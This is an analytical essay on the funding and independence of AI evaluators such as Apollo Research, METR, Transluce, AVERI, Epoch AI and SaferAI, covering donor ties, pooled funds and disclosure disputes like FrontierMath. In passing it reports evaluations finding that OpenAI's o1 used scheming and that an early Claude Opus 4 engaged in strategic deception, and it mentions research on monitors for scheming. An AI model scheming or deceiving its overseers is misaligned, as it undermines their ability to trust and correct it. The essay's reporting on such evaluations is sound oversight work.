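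Readers of such a comparison would also want to know whether any of the four companies is a client. FAR.AI promises to disclose whether paid consulting informed a piece of research, but that promise does not clearly cover a donor-funded comparison carried out while FAR.AI advises one of the companies on something else.

### Hiring someone else next time

The standard objection to paid evaluation is that a client who dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. Even an honest evaluator might therefore accept a narrower set of tests or choose the milder of two defensible words. A developer can always rely on its own staff or turn to another company, and Hobbhahn lists Irregular and Gray Swan among those working on evaluations or attacks on AI systems. Apollo says it will act to prevent a "race to the bottom" in evaluation quality, so it evidently takes the risk seriously.

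Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 evaluations for system cards between August 2024 and July 2026, of which 12 were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. The list does not include fees, so Apollo may have done some of them for free.

The list shows that harsh findings have not always ended a relationship. In December 2024 Apollo reported that OpenAI's o1 was capable of basic scheming and had used scheming as a strategy. OpenAI then had Apollo test nine more releases. In May 2025 Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and Anthropic brought Apollo back four months later. This is some evidence against the objection, but the list cannot show how the wording of a report changed before publication or which jobs Apollo never got.

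Fixed fees are the easiest reply to the objection and the weakest. They remove any reward for a favorable result in the current contract, but the developer still decides whether to offer another. A cap on the share of income from developers is a stronger safeguard. If every developer dropped FAR.AI at once, it would lose at most a tenth of its income, which would hurt it but not force it to close. Apollo has published no such cap and would find one hard to keep, since it raised money to meet growing demand. Selling its Watcher product to banks or software companies might help by making it less dependent on developers.

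Having several clients also helps, since no single one can then threaten an evaluator's survival. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* similarly credits diversified donor funding with helping FAR.AI stay independent while it works with developers. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, and all of them prefer favorable reports, so an evaluator with a reputation for harshness could lose several clients at once.

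Brundage has suggested a more thorough fix, under which "auditees can pay but not select." Developers would still cover the cost, perhaps through a pooled industry fund, but someone else would choose the evaluator, so a harsh report would not put the evaluator's next job at risk. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, from researchers at Oxford, recommends accreditation as part of a market for evaluations, which could at least stop a developer from switching to an incompetent evaluator. From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries. Because the developers commission the audits themselves, they may still be able to change auditors after an unfavorable audit.

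## Taking developers' money indirectly: staff donations and pooled funds

Staff donations and pooled funds give a developer less control over a nonprofit than direct payment does, so some nonprofits accept money that came from the AI industry as long as no developer can decide what they do with it. A developer that pays for an evaluation has influence over the evaluator because it can hire someone else next time. An engineer at the same company who gives the evaluator $50,000 of their own money has no contract to renew and usually no power to offer one. A company that pays into a fund and lets others pick the recipients also gives up much of its control.

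This compromise has practical advantages. The recipient can spend an unrestricted gift on rent, salaries or a project that the donor dislikes, and the donor's employer may never hear about it. People who work at AI companies are also unusually likely to understand why an evaluator's work matters, and many of them have become rich. An evaluator that refuses all their donations has to rely more on a few large foundations, which have their own preferences.

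The main worry is that donors own shares in the company being evaluated. Suppose an engineer holds $20 million of Anthropic stock and gives an evaluator $1 million. If a harsh report lowered Anthropic's value by 5%, the engineer would lose as much as they had given. The evaluator's staff can work this out even if nobody complains to them. Few reports would lower a company's value that much, though, and one annoyed engineer can withhold only their own donation. The pressure is more serious when a few donors at one company supply a large part of the evaluator's budget.

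### What Transluce counts as developer money

Transluce relies heavily on donations from developers' staff. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts. None came from the companies themselves. When Transluce last updated its policy, on November 3, 2026, it had not done any paid evaluations.

The policy would let Transluce accept payment from a developer, as long as the developer got no editorial control and did not put any area of research off limits. Transluce would disclose the payment and require the developer to do the same, even when the developer used the result to satisfy a regulator. Otherwise, a regulator might see a finding from an independent nonprofit without learning who had paid for it.

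The revenue shares don't show how many people donated. Transluce would have good reason to please a single Anthropic employee who supplied the whole 32%, but much less reason to please any one of forty who supplied it together. It could publish the number of donors, or the size of the largest gift, without naming anyone.

Transluce also promises to disclose, with each set of findings about a particular system, money from its developer, the developer's immediate competitors and the employees of either. Including competitors is sensible. Anthropic's employees may gain from a harsh report on OpenAI, so a reader of that report has as much reason to want the information as a reader of a mild report on Anthropic.

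Transluce counts the OpenAI Foundation as a developer because largely the same people govern it and OpenAI. Without that rule, Transluce could accept a large grant from the foundation and truthfully report that it had taken nothing from developers. But because the test depends on who runs an organization, a family foundation that an early Anthropic employee set up and funded with company shares would not count as a developer unless Anthropic's leaders also governed it. On a strict reading, its grants would not be staff donations either, since Transluce defines a developer employee as a person. METR's ban on staff donations is broader here because it also covers gifts made at an employee's direction.

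The definition of "developer employee" has a larger gap. It covers only people who worked for a developer when they gave the money. An engineer who leaves Anthropic on Friday and donates $1 million of its shares on Monday is not counted, even though the source of the money and the donor's interest in Anthropic's success are unchanged. Suppose Transluce had revenue of $10 million, including $3.2 million from Anthropic employees, one of whom was this engineer. If the engineer had resigned before giving, the published share would be 22% instead of 32%, and the disclosures that accompany Transluce's findings would omit the gift. The share of Transluce's 2025 revenue that came from Anthropic and OpenAI wealth could therefore be higher than 38%, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

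Transluce is stricter with its own staff. It recuses anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, including one held through a spouse or dependent, from evaluating that developer's systems. A researcher who had left Anthropic with a lot of stock could not work on an evaluation of Anthropic. Transluce evidently accepts that shares can bias someone after they have resigned, but it applies that idea only to the people who do its evaluations.

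There are reasons to treat donors differently from researchers. Donors don't write the conclusions, and it is much easier to ask them where they work than what they own. Some former employees also left because they thought their company was being reckless, and it would be odd to treat them as its representatives. But Transluce could close the gap without refusing anyone's money by adding a figure for former employees who still hold shares. The policy already defines "direct equity" as shares held outside a diversified fund, though none of its rules use the term.

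### AVERI takes staff money but not executives' money

AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, accepts donations from developers' employees as long as they are not executives. *The Launch of AVERI* lists "several non-executive employees and alums of frontier AI companies" among the institute's funders, alongside foundations, individuals and an insurer called the AI Underwriting Company. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a $13 million goal by its launch in January 2026. Brundage told Kahn that the staff donors "know where the bodies are buried" and "would love to see more accountability."

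This is a better argument than saying the donors have no influence. Someone who has worked at a developer and then pays for outsiders to inspect it probably wants the inspection to be good. Such donors may still own shares in their employer and be more eager to see a rival exposed. But employees who wanted to protect their company from scrutiny would be unlikely to fund an institute that is trying to make outside audits universal.

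Excluding executives also helps prevent a gift from becoming part of a bargain, or looking like one, since an executive may be able to decide whether AVERI gets access to a developer. A junior engineer has no such power. METR had a similar rule before it banned staff donations altogether. Transluce has no separate rule for executives, so it could apparently accept a gift from a developer's chief executive and report it in the same figure as an intern's.

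AVERI's launch announcement is vaguer about amounts. It states that no donor supplied a majority of the funding, so a single donor could have supplied 49%, and it gives no total for staff donations. AVERI is more open than Transluce about money from former employees, but readers cannot tell whether those gifts were trivial or made up a third of the budget.

The amounts became more important once AVERI started to examine companies. At its launch, it described itself as a think tank that would run some pilot audits but did not want to become an auditor. It has since audited Google DeepMind, and MINT reports that Brundage said AVERI took no compensation for the work. Readers of that audit would also want to know whether the developer employees who donated to AVERI work at DeepMind or at one of its rivals.

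Apollo Research and FAR.AI have no stated rule on staff donations. FAR.AI caps funding from developers and charities acting on their behalf, and Apollo bans grants from organizations it evaluates, so neither policy covers a personal gift from an engineer at a developer.

### The AI Safety Fund lost its independent manager

A company gives money to a pooled fund, and someone else then chooses the recipients. How much this protects the recipients depends on who chooses them, and that has changed at the AI Safety Fund.

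The fund dates from October 2023 and raised more than $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the investor Jaan Tallinn and three philanthropic organizations. The four companies also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety. The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, ran the fund at first, and an earlier version of the Forum's page described it as "administered independently." Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then.

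The Forum, the corporate donors' own association, now runs the fund. OpenAI does not necessarily pick the winners, and the philanthropic donors may act as a check. But a researcher who hopes for another grant now has reason to care what the Forum thinks, which in turn has reason to care what its members think. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at "urgent bottlenecks" in safety and security research. Whoever decides what counts as an urgent bottleneck has real power over what gets funded, even if outside experts judge the proposals. For example, a study of how developers treat whistleblowers might fall outside the call for proposals.

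In December 2025 the Forum announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total. At least three went to organizations that evaluate AI systems. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming, FAR.AI to measure a "safety-adversary gap" in language models, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm.

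The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a "rigorous review process" that chose among more than 100 proposals but does not identify the reviewers or final decision-makers. The call for proposals closed in January 2025, while Meridian was still in charge, so Meridian may have done much of the selection.

The grants are in tension with the recipients' own rules. A month before the announcement, Apollo had published a policy of refusing miscellaneous grants from any organization it evaluates. Apollo has evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both paid into the fund. It has not broken its rule as written, since it does not evaluate the Forum, but some of the money probably came from companies whose grants it would have had to refuse. FAR.AI has to decide whether the Forum counts as a charity acting on developers' behalf. If it does, the grant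 uses up some of FAR.AI's 10% allowance. The Forum probably should count, given who founded it and who paid into the fund.

### Who chooses The Alignment Project's grantees

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched The Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems act as people intend. It began with about £15 million from a coalition of governments, philanthropies and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. In February 2026 OpenAI added $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which was nearly half of the new money announced at the time and about a fifth of the new £27 million total.

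Here a government body, UK AISI, runs the selection. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which 101 reached the final stage and 60 won grants. UK AISI researchers helped the shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. A panel that excluded those researchers then assessed the revised proposals, and a selection board decided which to fund.

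OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that its grant did not influence this process and only increased the number of vetted projects that could get money. The timetable supports that, since applicants had to submit full proposals by mid-October 2025, four months before OpenAI announced the grant.

Companies that joined at the start had more opportunity to influence which applications were funded. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions, but did not specify how much weight those scores would carry. Anthropic was already in the coalition, so it may have had the chance to score proposals, though there is no sign that it did.

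A funder might also have some control over what grantees publish. When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) answered that restrictions would vary with the project and the funding source, and that they should check with the funder before sharing results. That may be harmless for a mathematician with a government grant, but an evaluator would need to read the funding agreement closely, because a right to approve publication is editorial control, whichever fund the money came through.

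UK AISI has a board of outside experts who guide the project's direction and research focus. One is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Another, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Many of the best people in the field have ties like these, and a board that excluded them would probably know less. But people from a company can still take part in the discussion even when its money is kept separate from the choice of grantees.

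All of this matters less than it would in a fund for evaluations. Most of the 60 projects are in fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science, and an economist studying incentives has little reason to change a result to please OpenAI. UK AISI is in a more delicate position, because it tests OpenAI's models and OpenAI supplied a fifth of the money for one of its main grant programs. It does not seem to be seeking donors for another round, though, since UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely.

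### Pooled grants to nonprofits that refuse company money

METR lists UK AISI among its funders, so OpenAI's money could in principle have reached METR through The Alignment Project, but nothing METR has published shows that it did. METR does not name the program behind the grant. UK AISI has run other grant schemes, and its core funding comes from the British government.

If the money had come through UK AISI, METR's statement that it has not accepted funding from AI companies would still be literally true, since UK AISI would have made the grant. METR also accepts money from the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which raise the same problem. If an OpenAI engineer gave to one of these funds without naming METR as the recipient, METR's ban on staff donations would not clearly apply. Accepting that money is defensible, because METR would owe the engineer nothing and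 might not know that they existed, but it means the ban doesn't keep out all of the staff's money.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, refuses donations from AI companies and takes no money from any government, so it could not accept a grant from UK AISI. METR would have to give up UK AISI's support to adopt the same rule, and it would gain little unless it thought the British government was passing on the developers' wishes as well as their money.

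### A joint fund for assessments

Existing pools mostly pay for research, but *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes one that would pay for assessments of the developers themselves. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a company spending $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund. The fund would select and pay the assessors, rotate them so that none worked with one company for too long, and give them a protected way to report interference.

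Like Brundage's idea that developers should pay but not select the assessor, this would stop a company from replacing a harsh assessor with a gentler one. Contributions would also rise with the industry's spending. But capital spending is an imperfect measure. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of their computing power from cloud companies, so some of the spending behind their models appears in other companies' accounts.

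The strongest objection is that developers, although they compete, all have an interest in cheap, narrow and lenient assessments. Contributors to a voluntary fund could pressure it by threatening to stop paying, just as a single client can pressure an assessor by going elsewhere.

The fund's independent manager is supposed to prevent this, and Koivula and Tlaie cite Meridian's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent. But Meridian had announced its closure the month before they published, and the Forum, the companies' own association, took over the AI Safety Fund. This did not require any plan to undermine the fund's independence, because the Forum was the obvious body to step in.

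Koivula and Tlaie's historical model has a related problem. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an inspection association that grew into the TÜV, which now certifies products ranging from cars to medical devices. Businesses that own boilers have a strong reason to want honest inspections, because an explosion can destroy their own premises. But if an AI model caused a catastrophe, most of the victims would be outside the company that built it. Koivula and Tlaie accept that the plan needs robust liability laws, which would give developers more reason to want accurate assessments by making them bear more of the harm they cause.

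A law could address the objection more directly by making the contributions compulsory and having a public authority appoint the fund's managers. Developers would still pay for the assessments, but they could no longer threaten to stop paying.

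## The objection that evaluators who refuse company money still depend on the industry

METR takes no money from developers or their staff, but early investors in a developer and foundations that hold its shares can still donate to METR. METR's researchers may also have friends at the companies they assess, or hope to work there. Some critics therefore think that refusing company payment removes only the most visible tie to the industry. Bak-Coleman set out the fullest version of this argument in the first of two essays, published on November 28, 2026.

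### Investors, charities and evaluators

The essay begins with the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which asks developers to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent." Developers already have staff who test models and consider safety. Outsiders are supposed to add independence, so if the forum's twelve members lack it, much of the case for embedding them inside developers disappears.

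Bak-Coleman then traces the funding of organizations that present themselves as independent evaluators. Charities start or support these organizations, and billionaires who invest in AI companies fund the charities. The companies don't pay the evaluators, but the billionaires still gain when the companies do well.

People also move between developers, funders and evaluators. Page Hedley, who runs the forum member Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, one of the funders on METR's list. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding advisor at Transluce. The essay allows for a few exceptions among the members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

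Finally, Bak-Coleman thinks nobody can measure independence, and that it depends on whether a reasonable outsider would see the evaluator as free from undue influence. METR applies this "reasonable person" test to the staff who work on an assessment, and Bak-Coleman extends it to the organization's funders. The extension seems fair, since an outsider who would worry about an analyst's shares would probably worry about a major donor's too.

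Because the argument is about trust, it doesn't require proof that anyone slanted a finding, and an evaluator can't refute it by pointing to honest reports. But it gives readers little help in deciding how much to worry, because the essay relies more on whether ties exist than on how large they are. A grant that covers half of an evaluator's budget counts about as much as one that covers a workshop.

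### How far the oil and tobacco comparison goes

Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, the charities were called "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluators "Cleaner Futures." Few people would trust Cleaner Futures to inspect an oil rig. The essay also mentions tobacco and links to the World Health Organization's 2017 statement on the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris funded.

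The comparison holds as far as the charity in the middle goes, because a donor who gives through a nonprofit still has an interest in the result, whether the product is oil or AI. In both cases, outsiders also have trouble checking the work, so they have to consider who paid for it.

The tobacco comparison works less well for the donors. Philip Morris itself paid for the tobacco foundation, whereas METR would refuse the equivalent gift from Anthropic. A closer parallel would be an early Philip Morris shareholder who gave money to lung cancer research. People might still question that donor's motives, but they would not assume that the researchers worked for the company.

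The donors' history also differs from that of tobacco companies, which paid for research that cast doubt on the harm from smoking. The main AI safety funders pay people to look for harm and publicize it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early Anthropic investor, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. In 2023 the institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which would have hurt Anthropic. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety research years before Anthropic existed, so it can't have started doing so to protect an Anthropic stake.

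Sincere concern about AI can produce a different bias, though. A funder who thinks AI is dangerous may also think that Anthropic is the most careful developer and hope that it stays ahead. An evaluator who shares this view might do honest work and still give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt more often than xAI. The oil comparison doesn't account for this bias, because people who fund environmental groups aren't hoping that one oil company will beat another.

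AI safety also has fewer alternative sources of money than climate science, which governments and universities have long supported. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, estimates that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has directed about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, or 30% to 40% of the funding it could track. That estimate is rough at best, since the article later gives the same $336 million as the total for all causes since 2011. Still, one grantmaker clearly plays a very large role in the field.

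### Which funders own shares in AI companies

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna launched in 2011 to give away Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Coefficient Giving began as the foundation's giving vehicle, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Even without that investment, his fortune was connected to frontier AI, because Facebook is now Meta, another developer.

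The most specific figure for the Anthropic stake comes from a social media post by Kevin Bass (kevinnbass, 2026), who wrote that Moskovitz had put the shares into Good Ventures, where they made up most of the portfolio. Bass valued them at $500 million in early 2025 and at more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. There is little doubt about the transfer, and Bak-Coleman links to a Forbes profile of the couple when discussing it. The $7.7 billion is best treated as an estimate, because Anthropic was still private, its shares had no daily market price, and Good Ventures may have sold some. US private foundations must publish tax returns that list their investments, which will eventually allow a better check.

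*Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million Series A round in May 2021 and is an observer on its board. The $124 million is the total from all investors, so it does not show how much Tallinn invested or what the stake is worth now. Tallinn also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given about $150 million since 2019.

Critics have paid less attention to Eric Schmidt, who ran Google for a decade and whose fortune comes largely from its shares. Anthropic named him among the investors in the funding round it announced in 2021. METR lists his philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, as a funder.

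These holdings may soon look small next to donations from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that this could come to $37.8 billion, though the co-founders have not named recipients. If much of the money reaches safety groups through existing foundations, Bak-Coleman's chain will start with the people who run the company as well as its investors.

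### Which safety organizations take their money

The table shows grants and other support that can be traced to these investors. It includes only known links, so there may be others. Open Philanthropy's grants came mostly from Good Ventures.

| Organization | Funder with a link to AI company shares | Known amount |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Survival and Flourishing Fund recommendations; Schmidt Sciences | Not published |
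| Apollo Research | Open Philanthropy | $2,178,700 |
| Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio | AI Safety Fund, to which Tallinn was one of several donors | Part of a round of more than $5 million |
| IAPS | Open Philanthropy | $2,916,898 |
| Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI | Open Philanthropy | About $25 million over several years |
| Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit | Open Philanthropy | Nearly half of operating revenue in 2022–2023 |
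| SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices | Tallinn | Primary funder; amount not given |

IAPS refuses money from all for-profit organizations, yet one of its largest known grants came from a grantmaker whose main backer had invested in Anthropic. The grant doesn't break IAPS's rule, and most of Good Ventures' past giving probably came from the Facebook fortune. But someone who read only the ban on corporate money would not guess this connection.

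SaferAI fits Bak-Coleman's description best. It scores twelve companies on 65 criteria, and Anthropic consistently comes first. An early Anthropic investor is its main funder, and an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board gives input on the rating method. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI has no published conflict of interest policy. Still, it has cut Anthropic's score three times, to the equivalent of only 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic may deserve first place, but SaferAI's choices have made that harder to believe.

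### Does METR depend on Good Ventures?

kevinnbass claimed that METR depends financially on the growth of Good Ventures' Anthropic stock and is in effect "on Anthropic's payroll." METR's published list of funders does not support this. It names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. Besides the Audacious Project and the UK AI Security Institute, it includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Pew and the British government would still have money to give if Anthropic failed tomorrow.

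METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR has since deliberately moved away from Open Philanthropy funding.

The list doesn't rule out the possibility that some of Good Ventures' money reaches METR, because it ends with "many others," gives no amounts and includes pooled funds whose donors METR does not name. Some of METR's money probably does come from people who have invested in Anthropic, which is a weaker version of Bass's claim. METR could show how much this matters by publishing each large funder's share of its income.

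Even an evaluator that Coefficient Giving funds directly would have only a weak reason to protect Anthropic's share price. Suppose the evaluator receives $2 million a year, and its harsh report lowers Anthropic's value by 5%. On Bass's figures, Good Ventures would lose about $385 million on paper. If Good Ventures then cut every grant by 5%, the evaluator would lose $100,000, much less than an evaluator paid by developers could lose if an annoyed client left.

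A dominant grantmaker has more influence through choosing whom to fund than through pressuring grantees. Coefficient Giving has described finding gaps in the field, recruiting founders and helping them start new organizations. It can pick people who already share its outlook and then leave them alone. Those people will probably take AI risk seriously, but they may be less likely to think that Anthropic should not build frontier models at all.

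### What METR gave up to keep companies cooperating

METR's own account of its work contains better evidence of dependence than Bass's post. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the project's design and METR's judgment calls. It let companies withdraw silently before they approved the use of their non-public information. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies.

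METR left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. Any careful author might do the same, and METR stands by its conclusions. But readers can't tell how many of those claims METR would have worked harder to establish if it had not needed the companies' cooperation again.

The four companies had paid METR nothing, so its funding rules had worked and the pressure came from another source. METR did get somewhat better terms than in some earlier arrangements, which had required it to submit reports for a company's approval. This time the companies could remove their non-public information but could not veto the report.

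### Friends, spouses and former colleagues

Gyges relies mostly on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares offices with some of them at Constellation. Gyges praises METR's candor but thinks METR understates the problem, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

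Regulators take such relationships seriously in accounting. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle US charges that two of its audit partners had become too close to people at client companies, in one case romantically. Sharing a home with a developer's employee would matter much more than sharing a lunch table with one at Constellation, but METR has not published which of its staff have ties to which company, or how close those ties are.

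Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his new job had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants. The marriage is still a good reason for someone other than Karnofsky to decide on those grants, particularly when the recipient assesses Anthropic.

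People also move between developers, funders and evaluators. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and METR researcher Ajeya Cotra previously worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman's second essay, mainly about gaps in the AEF-1 standard, gives another example, Luke Hewitt. He consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its GPT-4o system card, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

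Press coverage has often made this objection more crudely. Three days after Dario Amodei named METR as a possible embedded evaluator, the New York Post article *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026) traced METR's roots to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI. The article also brought up Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX and an early investor in Anthropic. His investment is a weak argument against METR. Fortune reports that FTX's Anthropic stake was sold to repay FTX's customers, so it gives no evaluator a reason to favor Anthropic today.

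The article does have a point about shared beliefs. People who have read the same essays and attended the same conferences may find the same arguments convincing, whoever pays them. This could make METR too alarmed about AI in general as easily as too trusting of Anthropic.

### Which objections the replies answer

Some of the overlap comes from the size of the field. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites a review that found only a few dozen people making AI safety grants worldwide, many of them junior. With so few people, some will sit on several boards even if nobody planned it. Friends may still go easy on each other, however the overlap arose.

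Evaluators also have to hire from the same pool of experts as developers, as Barnes has pointed out. This is a good defense of hiring developers' former employees, especially those who have sold their shares. Bak-Coleman expected this reply and dismissed it because his argument is about structure, not individuals. But selling the shares changes the structure, since the person no longer profits when the company does well.

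Refusing company money is a much weaker defense of evaluators who may want to work at a developer later. They have a reason to be agreeable now, and the pay gap that makes it hard for METR to recruit also makes a developer's offer more tempting. METR could ask staff to wait a year after assessing a company before joining it, but that would probably make hiring even harder and would not remove the incentive for someone willing to wait.

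Moskovitz transferred Anthropic shares to a charity, so he and his wife can no longer spend that money on themselves. This answers the charge of personal greed, but the charity can still give away more if Anthropic does well, and its grantees may benefit. Good Ventures could end this financial link by selling the shares, though it might then have less money for its other causes. If Bass's figures are right, selling everything in early 2025 would have meant about $7.2 billion less to give away.

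Recusal rules, such as Apollo Research's, apply to individual people's conflicts of interest, and so does Coefficient Giving's ban on staff trading in companies on a restricted list. Neither these rules nor Anthropic's condition that evaluators hold none of its equity covers shares that a funder owns.

Recusal also works only if enough unconflicted people remain to do the job. A large accounting firm can replace a partner whose spouse works for the client, but METR is small, and under Gyges's standard it might run out of qualified people. Funders are even harder to replace. SaferAI could quickly remove the Anthropic researcher from its advisory board, but it would have to find a new main funder to end its connection to Tallinn.

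## What organizations disclose about developer money

Transluce accepts donations from developers' staff and publishes the share of its revenue that comes from these donations. METR lets people with conflicts of interest work on an assessment as long as it discloses the conflicts. Both policies depend on readers getting the relevant facts in time to use them. In 2024 the research nonprofit Epoch AI did not give its readers such facts in time, and its late disclosure led to a dispute.

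### How OpenAI came to own FrontierMath

Epoch AI collects data on AI progress and measures what models can do. To create FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, it paid contributing mathematicians roughly $300 to $1,000, and more than 60 took part. A test like this works only if models haven't seen the answers in training, so Epoch kept nearly all the problems private. When the benchmark launched in November 2024, at least one news report explained that AI companies could not train on it because the problems were unpublished.

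OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of the FrontierMath benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a "holdout" set of 50 problems, which Epoch was still finalizing when it published these terms. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

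The public learned about OpenAI's role in FrontierMath in stages. The first version of the FrontierMath paper, from November 7, did not mention OpenAI. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, compared with about 2% for earlier models. OpenAI's funding became public only then, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported. Epoch updated the paper to acknowledge OpenAI but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them until January 2025, after people had complained on online forums.

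For anyone interpreting o3's score, the delay in disclosing that OpenAI had the solutions was worse than the delay in disclosing that it had paid for the test. The funding is a general reason for caution, but access to the solutions shows exactly what could have gone wrong. That access would have been a bigger problem for the benchmark than funding alone, even if OpenAI had paid nothing.

Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the FrontierMath problems. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, wrote that the company had verbally agreed not to. Models have since become so much better at mathematics that the jump in o3's score may well have been real. But Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, conceded in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath results, so the late disclosure hurt OpenAI too if the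 score was genuine.

The mathematicians separately complained that they learned of OpenAI's sponsorship only after handing over their problems. Some of them might have turned down work that could help an AI company improve its models. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling them that an AI company was sponsoring the benchmark, but Epoch told only those who asked, which Sevilla later called a mistake.

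Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding publicly. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. It could have postponed the launch until OpenAI agreed. Epoch had kept the right to publish whatever scores it found, but OpenAI could still decide when the public learned who had paid. A nonprofit that promises to name its funders has to secure the right to do so in the contract before signing. FAR.AI's non-disclosure agreements raise a similar question about what it can disclose of its paid work.

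Epoch has since promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to name the funders of any benchmark it releases. It also promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and to give AI companies equal access, either by publishing the problems or by selling access to any company that wants it. The promises about ownership and access should help more than the disclosure ones because they would remove an advantage like OpenAI's, not just reveal it. They came too late for FrontierMath. OpenAI was also the only AI company with access to Tier 4, a harder set of problems that Epoch added later.

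SecureBio, the biological-risk evaluator, has stricter rules about test data. It shares some tasks with no outside organization, and it regularly compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the rest. For the private tests it runs for developers, it withholds the solutions and reports only summary scores, so a developer can't tell which tasks to train for. Rules like these make the funder's identity matter less when interpreting a score.

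### Epoch's funding page

Epoch AI's *Funders*, with entries up to October 2026, now lists donations of $70,000 or more by name and date, and gives the amount for all but one (a Schmidt Sciences grant for a pilot project). Coefficient Giving's grants since June 2022 total about $47.8 million, or roughly 96% of the money in donations with a published amount. Nearly half of that $47.8 million came from one grant in October 2026. Readers who worry about Coefficient Giving's connection to Anthropic shares can see how heavily Epoch depends on that funder.

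Naming donors can also reveal ties that a general category would hide. Epoch's list includes $200,000 that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, awarded through the funding platform Manifund in January 2025. Under Transluce's definitions, a former employee's gift would not count as developer-linked money.

The page gives much less detail about developers, naming OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic with dates and a few words about each project, but no amounts. OpenAI has three entries, one for developing FrontierMath and two from 2026 for an audit of FrontierMath data and a verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems. Epoch may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. The list also mixes consulting with joint reports, so it isn't always clear whether anyone paid.

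A reader can work out Epoch's dependence on a charity almost to the dollar, but can't tell whether OpenAI supplied 1% of its income or 30%. The second figure matters more to someone worried about developers' influence. Epoch could publish its total revenue from developers each year as a percentage of its income, as Transluce does, without revealing the price of any one contract.

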